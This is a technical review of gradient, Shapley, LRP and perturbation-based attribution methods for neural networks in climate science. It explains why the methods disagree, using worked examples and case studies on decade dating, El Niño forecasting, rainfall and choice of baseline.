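In deep networks the gradient can vary erratically between almost identical inputs, which makes the map look like static. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over M copies of the input, each with its own random noise g:

SGᵢ = (1/M) × Σₘ ∂f(x + gₘ)/∂xᵢ

Sarpong and Commey explain that, with enough noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of a blurred version of the network. It therefore measures sensitivity in a neighbourhood of the input instead of at a single point. For x₁x₂, the average gradient is still (3, 2), because the slopes change linearly with the inputs and the noise cancels out. Averaging the absolute values of the gradients instead gives a result that is no longer the gradient of any blurred network.

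NoiseGrad leaves the input alone and multiplies the network's weights by random numbers close to 1:

NGᵢ = (1/N) × Σₙ ∂fₙ(x)/∂xᵢ

where fₙ is the network with the nth set of altered weights. Its scores describe a group of similar networks, and the trained one is only the centre of the group. That may suit a scientist who cares about patterns that would survive a slightly different training run, though multiplying weights by noise is not the same as training again. FusionGrad averages over both kinds of noise:

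FGᵢ = (1/MN) × Σₘ Σₙ ∂fₙ(x + gₘ)/∂xᵢ

The table lists what each method requires. A backward pass carries slopes or relevance from the output to all the inputs at once and takes little longer than a prediction. The figures for the three noise methods are the settings Bommer and colleagues used.

| Method | What it needs | Work for one map |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, input times gradient | Slopes of the output | One backward pass |
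| Integrated Gradients | Slopes and a baseline | Usually 20 to 300 backward passes |
| LRP | Weights and node values in every layer | One backward pass |
| Exact Shapley values | Outputs only, and a baseline | 2ᵈ predictions |
| KernelSHAP | Outputs only, and a baseline | One prediction per sampled combination and baseline |
| DeepSHAP | Node values in every layer, and a baseline | About one backward pass per baseline |
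| SmoothGrad | Slopes | 150 backward passes |
| NoiseGrad | Slopes and weights that the user can alter | 20 backward passes |
| FusionGrad | Slopes and weights that the user can alter | About 400 backward passes |

### When methods coincide and when they must differ

Some methods with different formulas are equivalent. Ancona and colleagues prove that LRP with the epsilon rule equals input times gradient if the network uses only ReLU functions and ε is negligible. An active ReLU node outputs its summed input unchanged, so its output divided by its input is 1, which is also its slope. An inactive node has an output and a slope of zero. The ratios that LRP multiplies together are therefore the same as the slopes used to compute the gradient. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a different way.

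The proof requires that the constants be assigned their share of the relevance. Both networks in the pair above then have scores of (3, −1), which equal input times gradient. These scores sum to 2 while the output is 1, and the remaining −1 is the constant's share. Sarpong and Commey state the result only for networks without constants, where there is no such share to assign.

In practice, the match between input times gradient and LRP is close but imperfect. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of chaotic flow, and found that the explanation methods fell into three families. Input times gradient correlated at 0.95 with LRP under the epsilon rule with a fairly large ε, but at only 0.68 when they used α = 1 and β = 0 in just one layer. A paper that reports only "LRP" therefore omits the choice of rule, which can matter more than the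 choice between LRP and input times gradient.

For a linear network without constants, input times gradient, Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and LRP with the z-rule all give the same scores if the baseline is zero. The alpha-beta rule with α = 1 and β = 0 can differ because it drops negative contributions. For x₁ − x₂ at (3, 1), it gives (2, 0), while the others give (3, −1). Ancona and colleagues show that the others' agreement cannot extend to networks in general. When inputs interact, a method that gives one score per input cannot correctly predict the effect of removing every group of inputs, where removal means setting them to zero. For x₁x₂ at (2, 3), removing x₁, x₂ or both lowers the output by 6, so the two scores would each have to be 6 and also sum to 6, which is impossible. Input times gradient correctly predicts the effect of removing each input separately, while Integrated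 Gradients and Shapley values correctly predict the effect of removing both.

A method is complete if its scores always sum to the output. The gradient cannot be complete, even for a linear network, because its scores are the same for every input while the output changes with the input.

Mathematicians have tried to settle the choice with axioms, properties that any good method should have. Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods of a certain form, only the Shapley value has a certain set of properties. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that Integrated Gradients is the only single-path method that treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that others have since found counterexamples to Sundararajan and colleagues' uniqueness claims, and it gives four sets of axioms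 that do single out Integrated Gradients. But if different axioms single out different methods, uniqueness cannot decide between them. A climate scientist would have to explain, without help from the mathematics, why the problem calls for one set of axioms over another.

### Opposite signs without an error

Methods can disagree about the sign of a score even when the function has no interactions between its inputs. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (Hui, Abbot and Webber, 2026) uses the example f = x₁ − x₂ at the point (1, −1), where the output is 2. The gradient is (1, −1). Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives (1, 1), since the scores are 1 × 1 and (−1) × (−1).

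Suppose a model predicts rainfall somewhere on land from temperature anomalies in two patches of ocean, one warm and one cold. The gradient correctly shows that warming the cold patch would reduce the rainfall, and Integrated Gradients correctly shows that the patch has added to the rainfall by being cold.

Both patches are red on the attribution map, but warming both by the same amount would not bring more rain, because x₁ − x₂ would stay the same. The output is constant along the direction (1, 1). A positive score therefore does not necessarily mean that warming the region would increase rain. To know what the score means physically, the reader needs the input map beside the attribution map, to see whether the region was warm or cold.

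Hui and colleagues conclude that this kind of attribution is of little use to scientists who want to influence the outcome. They propose a stricter definition, under which an explanation must be a pattern that reproduces the prediction when it is the network's only input. This requirement is reasonable for their purpose, which includes steering a simulated El Niño, but it does not make the ordinary scores wrong as an account of what each patch contributed.

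The same effect could explain why one of Krishna and colleagues' interviewees saw two explanations give a bankruptcy opposite signs. We cannot tell whether either explanation was wrong without knowing which methods the interviewee used.

### The impossibility theorem

Many users treat a positive attribution score as a sign that raising the input would raise the output. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that this inference can be no better than guessing. The theorem covers any method that is both complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that when the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's score depends only on its own function.

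A user wants to find out how the network behaves when one input varies within a small range around its present value. There are two possibilities, for instance that the output rises with the input or that it falls. The user sees only the scores and has to decide between them. The theorem makes two assumptions:

- The baseline gives some weight to values of the input outside the small range.
- The class of possible networks is rich enough to contain functions that behave in either way inside the range and follow a simple bent line outside it.

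Let p be the lowest rate at which the user's decision rule correctly recognises networks of the first type, and q the lowest rate for the second type. Then p + q ≤ 1. Tossing a coin gives p = q = ½, so no rule based on the scores can do better than that in the worst case.

When a network has a single input, completeness fixes the score at f(x) − f(x′), where x is the actual input and x′ is the baseline. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 1. One network computes f(x) = x, so its output rises steadily from 0 to 1. Another network's output rises from 0 to 1.5 as the input goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls to 1. The score is 1 for both networks, but a small increase in the input raises the first network's output and lowers the second's. The score depends only on the outputs at the baseline and the actual input, so it can't answer the user's question about the slope at the actual input.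 Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any local behaviour and any score, a sufficiently rich class of networks contains one that has both.

This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better on a network trained on real data. But Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that, for a simple family of curves with x = 1 and certain baselines, the score differs in sign from the slope in 25 to 50 percent of cases. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and used the scores to judge whether raising an input would increase the output and whether the output reacted much to the input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

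Climate maps are more like the images in the experiments than the tables, so the results give little reason to expect that switching to the gradient would solve the problem. However, the image tests changed one pixel at a time, while climate scientists usually ask about whole regions. The theorem extends to groups of inputs, but a region may have a smoother and more predictable effect on a trained network than a single pixel.

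The theorem still allows explanation methods to succeed in some cases. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds if the change is small enough. If the network is linear, most methods recover its behaviour correctly. A user who knows something about the network beyond its scores, such as that its output never falls as a certain input rises, may be able to rule out the problem cases.

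A scientist can also skip the scores, change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that for ten inputs, about 20,000 runs can detect a reaction of more than 1 percent to a 5 percent change with over 90 percent reliability, provided that the network's output cannot change too steeply. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so nobody could test every pattern on a world map this way. But a scientist with a specific hypothesis, such as that a warmer North Atlantic raises the prediction, can test it with a handful of runs.

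The theorem concerns what a user can infer from the scores of one method, and it would still hold if everyone used the same method. Sarpong and Commey summarise it as a result that methods have to disagree with each other, which it is not. Attribution scores can still be correct under the theorem. In the one-input example, the input did contribute 1 compared with the baseline in both networks.

### Different questions and approximation error

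Two maps can also differ because at least one is a poor estimate of what it is supposed to measure. More computing can reduce that error, but it cannot remove a difference between what two methods measure. For x₁x₂, Integrated Gradients gives (3, 3) and the gradient gives (3, 2), and running Integrated Gradients with 10,000 steps will not bring the two results any closer.

If a method samples at random, the user can estimate its error by repeating the calculation with new random numbers. If two KernelSHAP maps of the same prediction differ as much as KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients do, the difference between the methods is not yet worth interpreting. Quadrupling the number of random input orders used to estimate Shapley values halves the typical error. Integrated Gradients doesn't sample at random, but the user can check for numerical error by comparing the sum of its attributions with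 f(x) − f(x′).

DeepSHAP can pass both checks, giving the correct total and the same answer every time, and still be wrong. A network can compute min(x₁, x₂) for positive inputs as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The ReLU node outputs zero both at (1, 3) and at the zero baseline, so its ratio is zero and no credit passes back through it. DeepSHAP therefore gives (1, 0), while the Shapley value is (½, ½). This is a counterexample to Sarpong and Commey's description of DeepSHAP as exact for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline. On a small problem, a user can compare DeepSHAP with exact Shapley values. That is impossible on a map with thousands of grid boxes, although grouping the boxes into ten or so regions would make an exact calculation feasible for the regions.

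Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement is informative about the network only if the methods share choices such as the baseline, the path and the meaning of absence. This is a useful warning against reading too much into a difference, but it is too strict. Input times gradient and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline give identical scores for a linear network. If their scores differ by more than the approximation error, the slopes must change somewhere between zero and the actual input. For x₁x₂, the scores (6, 6) and (3, 3) differ because each input's effect depends on the other, a property of the function that can't be seen from either set of scores by itself.

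## Two climate networks explained by several methods

The small functions above show that explanation methods can disagree, but not how much they disagree on a network trained with climate data, or whether the disagreement would change a scientist's conclusion. Two studies let us examine these questions because each applied several methods to a single climate network. One network predicts which decade a world temperature map comes from, and the other forecasts El Niño.

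### Assigning a temperature map to its decade

In 2021, Zachary Labe and Elizabeth Barnes trained a network to identify which decade a world map of one year's average air temperature came from. They wanted to find the regions where climate change leaves a recognisable mark. Natural swings in temperature hide the warming in many places, so the network has to rely on regions where the warming is still detectable.

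Bommer and colleagues later rebuilt the task with 40 simulations of the years 1920 to 2080 from CESM1, an American physical climate model. All 40 have the same greenhouse gas levels and other outside influences. Each yearly map has 144 by 95 grid boxes, or 13,680 in all. The team standardised the temperatures in each box separately and set aside eight simulations for testing.

The network assigns a probability to each of 20 classes, one for each decade between 1900 and 2100. Averaging the decades' central years, weighted by these probabilities, gives a single year. For example, a probability of 0.3 for the decade centred on 2005 and 0.7 for the one centred on 2015 gives 0.3 × 2005 + 0.7 × 2015 = 2012.

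Labe and Barnes explained their network with LRP. The North Atlantic, the Southern Ocean and Southeast Asia stood out, especially before the early 21st century. Southeast Asia was important for networks trained on simulations in which industrial aerosols (fine particles that mostly cool the surface) changed over time, but not for those trained on simulations that kept aerosols at their 1920 level. They inferred that aerosol emissions in the region helped the network date the maps.

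To test these results, they retrained each network 100 times on different selections of the simulations and found the same regions. They also trained networks on shuffled maps, which contain no trend, and ignored any relevance too weak to distinguish from what those networks produced. Neither check used a second explanation method, and their LRP rule kept only positive contributions.

### Two maps of the year 2068

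Bommer and colleagues explained the rebuilt network's prediction for 2068 with DeepSHAP and with LRP under the z-rule, which keeps negative contributions. In both maps, red marks boxes that raised the output for the predicted decade and blue marks boxes that lowered it. The maps share features in Australia and throughout the Antarctic. Elsewhere the signs conflict, and the two maps show different evidence in the North Atlantic. A patch of ocean there cools while most of the world warms, and the original study had found that it contributed to the prediction in every decade.

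A scientist who made only the map in which part of the cold patch is red would conclude that the patch helped the network recognise the 2060s, and might propose it as a fingerprint of climate change. If she had made only the other map, in which the same boxes are blue, she would conclude that the patch counted against the 2060s and that evidence from elsewhere outweighed it. She could easily defend either conclusion, because a persistent cold patch could be a sign of a changed climate, but cold water could also make the temperatures resemble those of an earlier, cooler decade. If she only wanted to know whether Australia and Antarctica mattered, she would probably reach the same answer from either map.

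Bommer and colleagues attribute the conflicting signs to how the two methods work. DeepSHAP is based on removing inputs, while LRP with the z-rule is equivalent to input times gradient. This doesn't fully explain the conflict, because they gave DeepSHAP a baseline of zeros, which input times gradient also uses implicitly. In a ReLU network without constants, the two methods would therefore give identical scores. The difference must come from the constants the network adds at its nodes, or from how the software treats the final layer.

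A network with one input shows how constants can reverse a sign:

f(x) = 3 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5)

As x increases from 0, the output rises to 1.5 at x = 0.5, then falls to 1 at x = 1. At x = 1, DeepSHAP gives the input a score of 1 because the output is 1 higher than at the baseline. Input times gradient gives −1 because the slope there is −1.

The decade task could easily produce this kind of curve. As the North Atlantic patch cools towards its typical temperature in the 2060s, the output for that decade should rise. If the patch cools further, the input looks more like the 2070s and the output should fall. Both maps would then be correct, because the patch raised the output compared with average conditions, but cooling it further would lower the output. Bommer and colleagues did not test this explanation, but a scientist could test it by changing the patch's temperature in small steps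 and rerunning the network each time.

Comparing the 2068 maps casts doubt on any claim about the sign of the North Atlantic's contribution that rests on one method. It does not overturn the earlier study by Labe and Barnes, who averaged their maps over 40-year periods and drew no conclusion about negative contributions. Bommer and colleagues chose the single year 2068 to illustrate the risk of picking a method without enough information.

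### Four explanations of one El Niño forecast

Hui and colleagues, who used the example x₁ − x₂ to show how signs can conflict, also compared methods on a full forecasting problem. They used 12,000 years of output from the Zebiak–Cane model, a simplified physical climate model of the tropical Pacific. The task was to predict the future temperature anomaly of the eastern equatorial Pacific from 2,162 inputs. Two of these gave the time of year, and the rest gave sea-surface temperature, two components of the ocean currents, and the depth of the thermocline, the boundary between the warm upper ocean and the cold water below.

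Hui and colleagues trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network, and a transformer, which divides the map into small blocks and relates them to each other. All three accounted for more than 95 percent of the variation in the output ten months ahead. They then used the gradient, Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP and a new method to explain the ten-month forecast of the strongest El Niño in the test data, which peaked at 4.45 °C above normal.

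The new method uses the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. It starts from the network's gradient gⱼ at each of n training states, multiplies every pair of entries in that gradient, and averages the resulting tables of products:

M = (1/n) Σⱼ gⱼgⱼᵀ

The matrix M records which combinations of inputs the network responds to across the whole dataset. Averaging the products, instead of the gradients themselves, prevents slopes of opposite sign from cancelling. The explanation for an input x is then

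e = M^(1/2) (x − μ)

rescaled to length 1, where μ is the average state. The multiplication picks out the parts of the current anomaly that lie along the combinations in M.

For the function x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1), AGOP gives (0.71, −0.71), which has the same direction as the gradient, while Integrated Gradients gives (1, 1). If the second patch is at its normal temperature, the input is (1, 0) and Integrated Gradients gives (1, 0), but AGOP still gives (0.71, −0.71). An AGOP score is therefore not a contribution in the ordinary sense, because a place with no anomaly can have a large score.

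On the convolutional network, the AGOP map has positive thermocline scores along the equator and negative ones in the southeastern Pacific. The equatorial band fits an established theory that warm water builds up along the equator before an El Niño. The simplest version of that theory does not predict the southeastern area, and Hui and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that may apply only to the Zebiak–Cane model. The pattern is present in the simulation, where the equatorial anomaly had the expected sign ten months before 19 of the 20 strongest warm events, and the southeastern anomaly did before all 20.

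Ocean currents account for 54.5 percent of the sum of squared scores in this AGOP map. Yet the currents in the map have an overlap of only 0.33 with the average currents before strong El Niño events, where 1 would mean the same pattern. This part of the map shows what the network is sensitive to, but it gives little information about what usually happens before an El Niño.

The other three maps are rougher, and Hui and colleagues offer no physical interpretation of them. AGOP maps also vary with the network. The fully connected network's map has small irregularities in the currents, and the transformer's has blocky patches with no obvious physical meaning. The transformer's forecasts were about as good as the fully connected network's, but a scientist who trained only the transformer could have mistaken the patches for features of the ocean.

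### What the four scores measure

Hui and colleagues gave each map four scores, all with a best value of 1:

- Sensitivity is the effect of a small step along the map's pattern, as a fraction of the largest effect that any step of that size could have.
- Attribution compares the full prediction with the prediction from only the part of the input that lies along the pattern. If that part produces half of the change from the average state, or twice the change, the score is 0.5.
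- Robustness is the average overlap between the map and those for the most similar 1 percent of training states.
- Coherence measures how similar neighbouring boxes are. A checkerboard scores −1 and a uniform field scores 1.

The convolutional network's forecast of the extreme El Niño gave these results:

| Method | Sensitivity | Attribution | Robustness | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGOP | 0.36 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
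| GradientSHAP | 0.37 | 0.0015 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.27 | 0.035 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gradient | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

AGOP had the highest attribution, robustness and coherence scores on all three networks. The gradient always scores 1 for sensitivity, because it is by definition the direction of greatest change. AGOP had the second-highest sensitivity on one network, but GradientSHAP narrowly beat it on the convolutional network, and both GradientSHAP and Integrated Gradients clearly beat it on the transformer.

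Some results depended heavily on the network. The gradient scored 0.87 for attribution on the fully connected network and 0.037 on the transformer, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.14 and 0.67. A scientist who chose between these two methods by their attribution scores would have made opposite choices for the two networks, which forecast El Niño about equally well.

Neither Integrated Gradients nor GradientSHAP is meant to give a pattern that reproduces the prediction, so their low attribution scores do not show that they failed at their intended task. For the function x₁ − x₂ at (1, −1), Integrated Gradients would score 0 even though both of its contributions are exact. Hui and colleagues also designed AGOP to do well on the four scores they had defined, which partly explains its lead.

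The sensitivity column also shows how similar each map is to the gradient map, because the score is the overlap between the two, ignoring an overall change of sign. On the convolutional network, none of the other three maps overlapped with the gradient map by more than 0.37.

### Pushing the physical model along a pattern

Hui and colleagues then tested whether the patterns mattered in the Zebiak–Cane model as well as in the network. They adjusted the state of the simulated ocean nine times over three months so that it ended up containing a chosen amount of the AGOP pattern. Then they let the model run freely for ten months.

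Reducing the AGOP pattern in the state that led to the extreme El Niño weakened the event and eventually reversed it. Adding more of the pattern made little difference. Another experiment started from ten ordinary states and raised the pattern to the level that had preceded the extreme event. Nine of the ten runs ended between 4.33 and 4.59 °C above normal, close to the original 4.45 °C, and the other reached 3.16 °C. The corresponding La Niña experiment produced cooling of 1.46 to 1.86 °C in nine runs, compared with 2.14 °C in the original event. The tenth run failed for numerical reasons.

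They repeated the experiment with patterns from the other methods. AGOP produced the most warming on average, but the gradient also moved the temperature in the intended direction in every completed run. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP were less consistent, as expected from the x₁ − x₂ example.

The experiment is much stronger evidence than a map that looks plausible, but it doesn't isolate the parts of the pattern. Hui and colleagues chose adjustments that resemble the model's usual variations, so a push along the AGOP pattern also changes whatever normally varies with it. The southeastern area might be important itself, or it might only vary with something else that is important. Van Loon and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by holding one region of the ocean fixed, and a run that did the same for the southeastern Pacific could test whether that area matters.

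Hui and colleagues also tested a simpler pattern, the average of the ocean states that preceded the strongest 10 percent of events, which requires no network or explanation method. Pushing the model along this pattern always moved the temperature in the right direction, and for La Niña it cooled the ocean about as much as AGOP did.

### How researchers measure disagreement

The measures that Krishna and colleagues built from their interviews make it possible to say how far two explanations differ. Most of them look only at the k inputs with the largest scores, regardless of sign. Take two invented maps with five regions:

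| Region | Map A | Map B |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | +5 | +5 |
| Antarctica | +4 | +3 |
| North Atlantic | +3 | −4 |
| Southern Ocean | +2 | +2 |
| Southeast Asia | +1 | +1 |

With k = 3, the measures give these results:

- Feature agreement is the share of the top k that both maps contain. Both have Australia, Antarctica and the North Atlantic, so it is 3/3 = 1.
- Sign agreement also requires the same sign. The North Atlantic fails, which leaves 2/3.
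- Rank agreement requires the same position instead. Only Australia qualifies, so it is 1/3.
- Signed rank agreement requires both the sign and the position to match, and is also 1/3.
- Rank correlation compares the two orderings of all five regions. If size alone determines the order, it is 0.9.
- Pairwise rank agreement is the share of all pairs of regions that come in the same order. Nine of the ten pairs do, so it is 0.9.

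The same two maps therefore agree perfectly, fairly well or poorly, depending on the measure. A paper that reported only feature agreement or rank correlation would not show that the maps have opposite signs in the North Atlantic.

Krishna and colleagues applied these measures to tables, news texts and photographs. On the seven-input network for COMPAS risk scores, ten of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for some predictions. The gradient and SmoothGrad, which are sensitivity methods, agreed strongly with each other. So did input times gradient and Integrated Gradients, which are attribution methods, but the two groups disagreed strongly. Disagreement was generally greater on a credit dataset with 20 inputs, and greater still on the texts, where rank agreement was mostly below 0.1.

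Some of these values need a comparison with chance. Any two lists of the top five out of seven inputs share at least three, so feature agreement cannot fall below 0.6, and random lists would average about 0.71. Rank agreement can be low even when two lists are nearly the same. If one method puts an extra word at the top of its list and the rest follow in the same order, every position shifts and rank agreement drops to zero.

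Krishna and colleagues found that LIME and KernelSHAP had a feature agreement of 0.95 and a rank correlation of 0.90 when applied to large segments of photographs. For single pixels, the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. The researchers suggest that the size of the units may explain the difference, in which case climate scientists would do better to compare regions than grid boxes. But the two comparisons also used different methods, and Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad disagreed strongly on tabular data as well.

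The measured agreement between methods can also depend on whether the measure includes the sign. On the three-variable Lorenz system, Higgs and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.08 to 0.02) between the gradient and the group that contains input times gradient and LRP. When they ignored the signs, the correlation rose to as much as 0.35. The methods agreed somewhat about which inputs were important, but not about the direction of their influence.

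### Agreement of maps and consistency of conclusions

None of these measures shows directly whether a scientific conclusion would survive a change of method. This consistency of conclusions depends on what the scientist wants to claim. In the invented example, both maps support the claim that Australia had the largest effect, but only one supports the claim that the North Atlantic counted towards the prediction.

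Two methods can produce very different maps that support the same conclusion. If one method gives its five highest scores to five boxes in the tropical Pacific and another picks the five boxes next to them, feature agreement is zero, but a scientist would still conclude from either map that the network relies on the tropical Pacific. This is likely to happen with climate data, where neighbouring boxes carry almost the same information. In the El Niño experiments, for example, the AGOP and gradient maps had an overlap of only 0.36, but pushing the physical model along either pattern changed the temperature in the intended direction every time.

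Two maps can also correlate strongly and still support opposite conclusions. The part of the North Atlantic that Bommer and colleagues enlarged for 2068 covers roughly 4 percent of the grid boxes. If two world maps had scores all of the same size, half positive and half negative, and differed only in that every sign in this region was reversed, their correlation would still be about 0.91. Most readers would call these maps nearly identical, but they would lead to opposite conclusions about the role of the North Atlantic.

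A claim about one region therefore gets little support from high agreement across a whole map, and low agreement is only weak evidence against a broad claim. It is more useful to compare the methods on the particular question, such as whether the average score over the North Atlantic is positive or negative.

### A rainfall study in which three methods agreed

In some published work, the conclusion held across methods. Ham, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Anthropogenic fingerprints in daily precipitation revealed by deep learning*, trained a convolutional network on 80 simulations to estimate a year's global average temperature from a map of one day's rainfall. When they gave it observed rainfall, its estimates from the mid-2010s onwards were above the range of natural variation on more than half of all days. This finding comes from the network's predictions alone, so it doesn't depend on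 an explanation method.

Ham and colleagues separated the rainfall into slow and fast variations and found that most of the upward trend in the estimates came from changes lasting less than ten days. To find the regions responsible, they used occlusion, which sets a patch of the input to zero and records how the prediction changes. They occluded patches of 7 by 7 boxes across the map and calculated the trend in each patch's effect from 1980 to 2020. The effect increased most in the tropical eastern Pacific north of the equator, northern South America, the North Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean. They found the same regions when they used smaller patches, SHAP or Integrated Gradients.

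Higgs and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is robust to the choice of method. It is good evidence for the broad regions, but the three methods are less independent than they look. All of them measure an effect relative to a reference input, and none is a sensitivity method. Higgs and colleagues also report that SHAP and Integrated Gradients gave almost identical results in earlier regression studies when they shared a baseline. Taking trends over four decades also averages out many differences between individual maps. Ham and colleagues show the resemblance in maps but don't quantify it.

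The physical conclusion has support beyond the maps. In these regions, both unusually wet and unusually dry days raised the network's temperature estimate, which suggested that it was responding to more variable rainfall. Ham and colleagues checked this in the rainfall records, without the network, and found that day-to-day variability had increased in the regions by more than natural variation would explain. That increase would be in the data even if all three explanation methods shared a fault. Rain gauges also showed an increase in the eastern United States, which lies inside the North Atlantic region, but no clear pattern in the western United States, which lies outside it.

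### How often a conclusion changes

These studies illustrate the problem but cannot show how common it is, because Bommer and colleagues picked 2068 to demonstrate a disagreement and Hui and colleagues analysed the most extreme El Niño in their data. The published literature as a whole may overstate agreement, because researchers who try a second method and get a confusing result can leave it out.

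No one appears to have counted how many published climate findings would change with a different explanation method. Krishna and colleagues measured differences between explanations, and their interviewees reported disagreement, not reversed conclusions. To count the affected findings, someone would have to collect papers whose networks and data are available, write down each paper's main claim before running anything, and repeat the analysis with two or three other suitable methods. They would also have to separate claims about which regions matter from claims about signs, since the cases above suggest that signs change more easily between methods.

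Some researchers now use several methods from the start. *Changes in United States summer temperatures revealed by explainable neural networks* describes a network that identifies the year from a map of American summer temperatures, a task much like the decade task, and uses several attribution methods to explain the network. If more papers did this and reported where the methods disagreed, researchers could make the count from the literature without rerunning every network.

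## Settings within a method that change the explanation

Two groups can apply Integrated Gradients to the same prediction of the same network and get maps with opposite signs because they chose different baselines, which the method requires. Other methods require the user to choose how to hide part of the input or how to group grid boxes. A paper that names only its method therefore leaves out much of what produced the map. The map also depends on the trained network, since another network with the same accuracy may rely on different regions.

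### Four baselines for one prediction

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023), in *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, used 80 simulations of the years 1850 to 2100 from CESM2, a newer version of the physical climate model in the decade study. They gave a network a world map, divided into 10,512 grid boxes, of one year's temperature in one simulation. The network had to estimate that year's global average temperature across all 80 simulations. Natural swings largely cancel in such an average, so the network had to separate them from the warming caused by outside influences, such as greenhouse gases. Its average error on test simulations was about 0.07 °C.

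They then explained one prediction, 15.4 °C for a map of 2022, using four baselines. The scores have to add up to the difference between this prediction and the network's output for the baseline, so each baseline gave a different total to divide among the grid boxes.

| Baseline | Output for the baseline | Sum of the scores | Regions with the largest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 °C everywhere | About 0 °C | +15.4 °C | Most of the area from 55°S to 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
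| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | +1.3 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 °C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0 °C | −2.6 °C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With a zero field as the baseline, the map shows which parts of the world made the network predict 15.4 °C instead of 0 °C. Mamalakis and colleagues infer from the map that the network has learned that the tropics and subtropics store heat from the sun and the greenhouse effect. The scores don't fully support this, because tropical temperatures are far from 0 °C, so a tropical box gets a large score even if the network gives it only a modest weight. The baseline also depends on the unit of temperature, since a zero field in kelvin would represent a planet at absolute zero.

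With the 1850–1880 baseline, the map shows which regions made the network estimate a warmer climate for 2022 than for the late 19th century. Most readers would probably expect this from an explanation map of global warming. The high latitudes score close to zero, although they warmed a great deal. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that temperatures there vary so much naturally that the network learned not to rely on them.

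A scientist can also use a baseline like 2025 to test whether a network ignores something irrelevant. In that simulated year, the tropical Pacific showed a strong pattern from the El Niño cycle, a natural swing that the network should ignore. The scores in that region were small, which suggests that it did.

The Himalayas have positive scores when the baseline is 1850–1880 and negative scores when it is 2070–2100. For a linear network, the score of a box is its weight times the difference between its temperature and the baseline temperature. For example, if a box has a weight of 0.1 and a temperature of 5 °C in 2022, its score is +0.2 with a baseline of 3 °C and −0.4 with a baseline of 9 °C. Both scores are correct, so the statement that the Himalayas raised the prediction is incomplete without the baseline.

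Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps for each of the four baselines, so the choice of baseline mattered far more here than the choice between these methods. Mamalakis and colleagues think the maps matched because the task is nearly linear. They got very similar results from a network with 12 hidden layers instead of two. Like Sarpong and Commey, they want methods compared on the same baseline.

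### The baseline that comes with standardised data

Input times gradient has no setting for the baseline, so users can choose one without noticing when they prepare the data. Suppose a grid box averages 10 °C with a standard deviation of 2 °C, and this year it is at 13 °C, which gives a standardised value of (13 − 10)/2 = 1.5. If the network's output rises by 0.5 for each degree, it rises by 1 for each standardised unit. Input times gradient then gives 13 × 0.5 = 6.5 for the raw temperature and 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 for the standardised one, although the prediction is the same.

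For an average m, a standard deviation s and a standardised value z = (x − m)/s, the score is

z × ∂f/∂z = (x − m)/s × s × ∂f/∂x = (x − m) × ∂f/∂x

Subtracting the average changes the score because it moves the baseline from zero to the average climate. Dividing by the standard deviation has no effect, since the standard deviation cancels. Both points also hold for LRP when its rule is equivalent to input times gradient.

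Higgs and colleagues think a variable near its average should get a low score, because it does little to move the prediction away from the average prediction. They also warn that the average may be a state the real system never reaches. The average also depends on which years are included. If scientists standardise simulations of 1920 to 2080 with the average of the whole period, most places in the 1950s count as cold. If they use the average of 1951 to 1980 instead, the same places count as normal and their scores shrink, even if the networks using the two averages make identical predictions.

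An average value can also be important evidence. For example, a network may have to recognise neutral months, when there is neither El Niño nor La Niña. A near-average temperature in the tropical Pacific identifies these months, but input times gradient gives that region a score near zero. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that any method with a built-in zero baseline has this problem.

They consider a single baseline sufficient for classification if it favours none of the classes. The average climate may not meet this condition, because the network that dates temperature maps would probably assign an average over 1920 to 2080 to a year in the early 21st century. A scientist can check this by giving the baseline to the network and reading the output.

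### What to put in place of a hidden patch

An occlusion test, such as the one Ham and colleagues ran on rainfall maps, hides part of the input. The user has to fill the hidden patch with something, because a network can't process a map with a hole in it. Schlegel and Hänsch (*On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, 2026) varied both the patch and its replacement for a network that finds flood water in satellite radar images.

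The researchers used about 450 hand-labelled images of 512 by 512 pixels from eleven floods, and trained the network on 60 percent of them. The network gives each pixel a probability of being water. To score a patch, they replaced it and measured how much the water probability fell, on average, in the rest of the area the network had classified as water. A positive score means the patch supported the water prediction, and a negative score means it interfered with that prediction.

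The patches were squares with sides of 8, 32 or 128 pixels, or superpixels, irregular segments that follow the edges in an image. The replacements were:

- the darkest value in the image
- the average value of the background, which is everything except water
- a random value typical of the patch's surroundings
- a patch from another image
- the patch's own pixels in random order.

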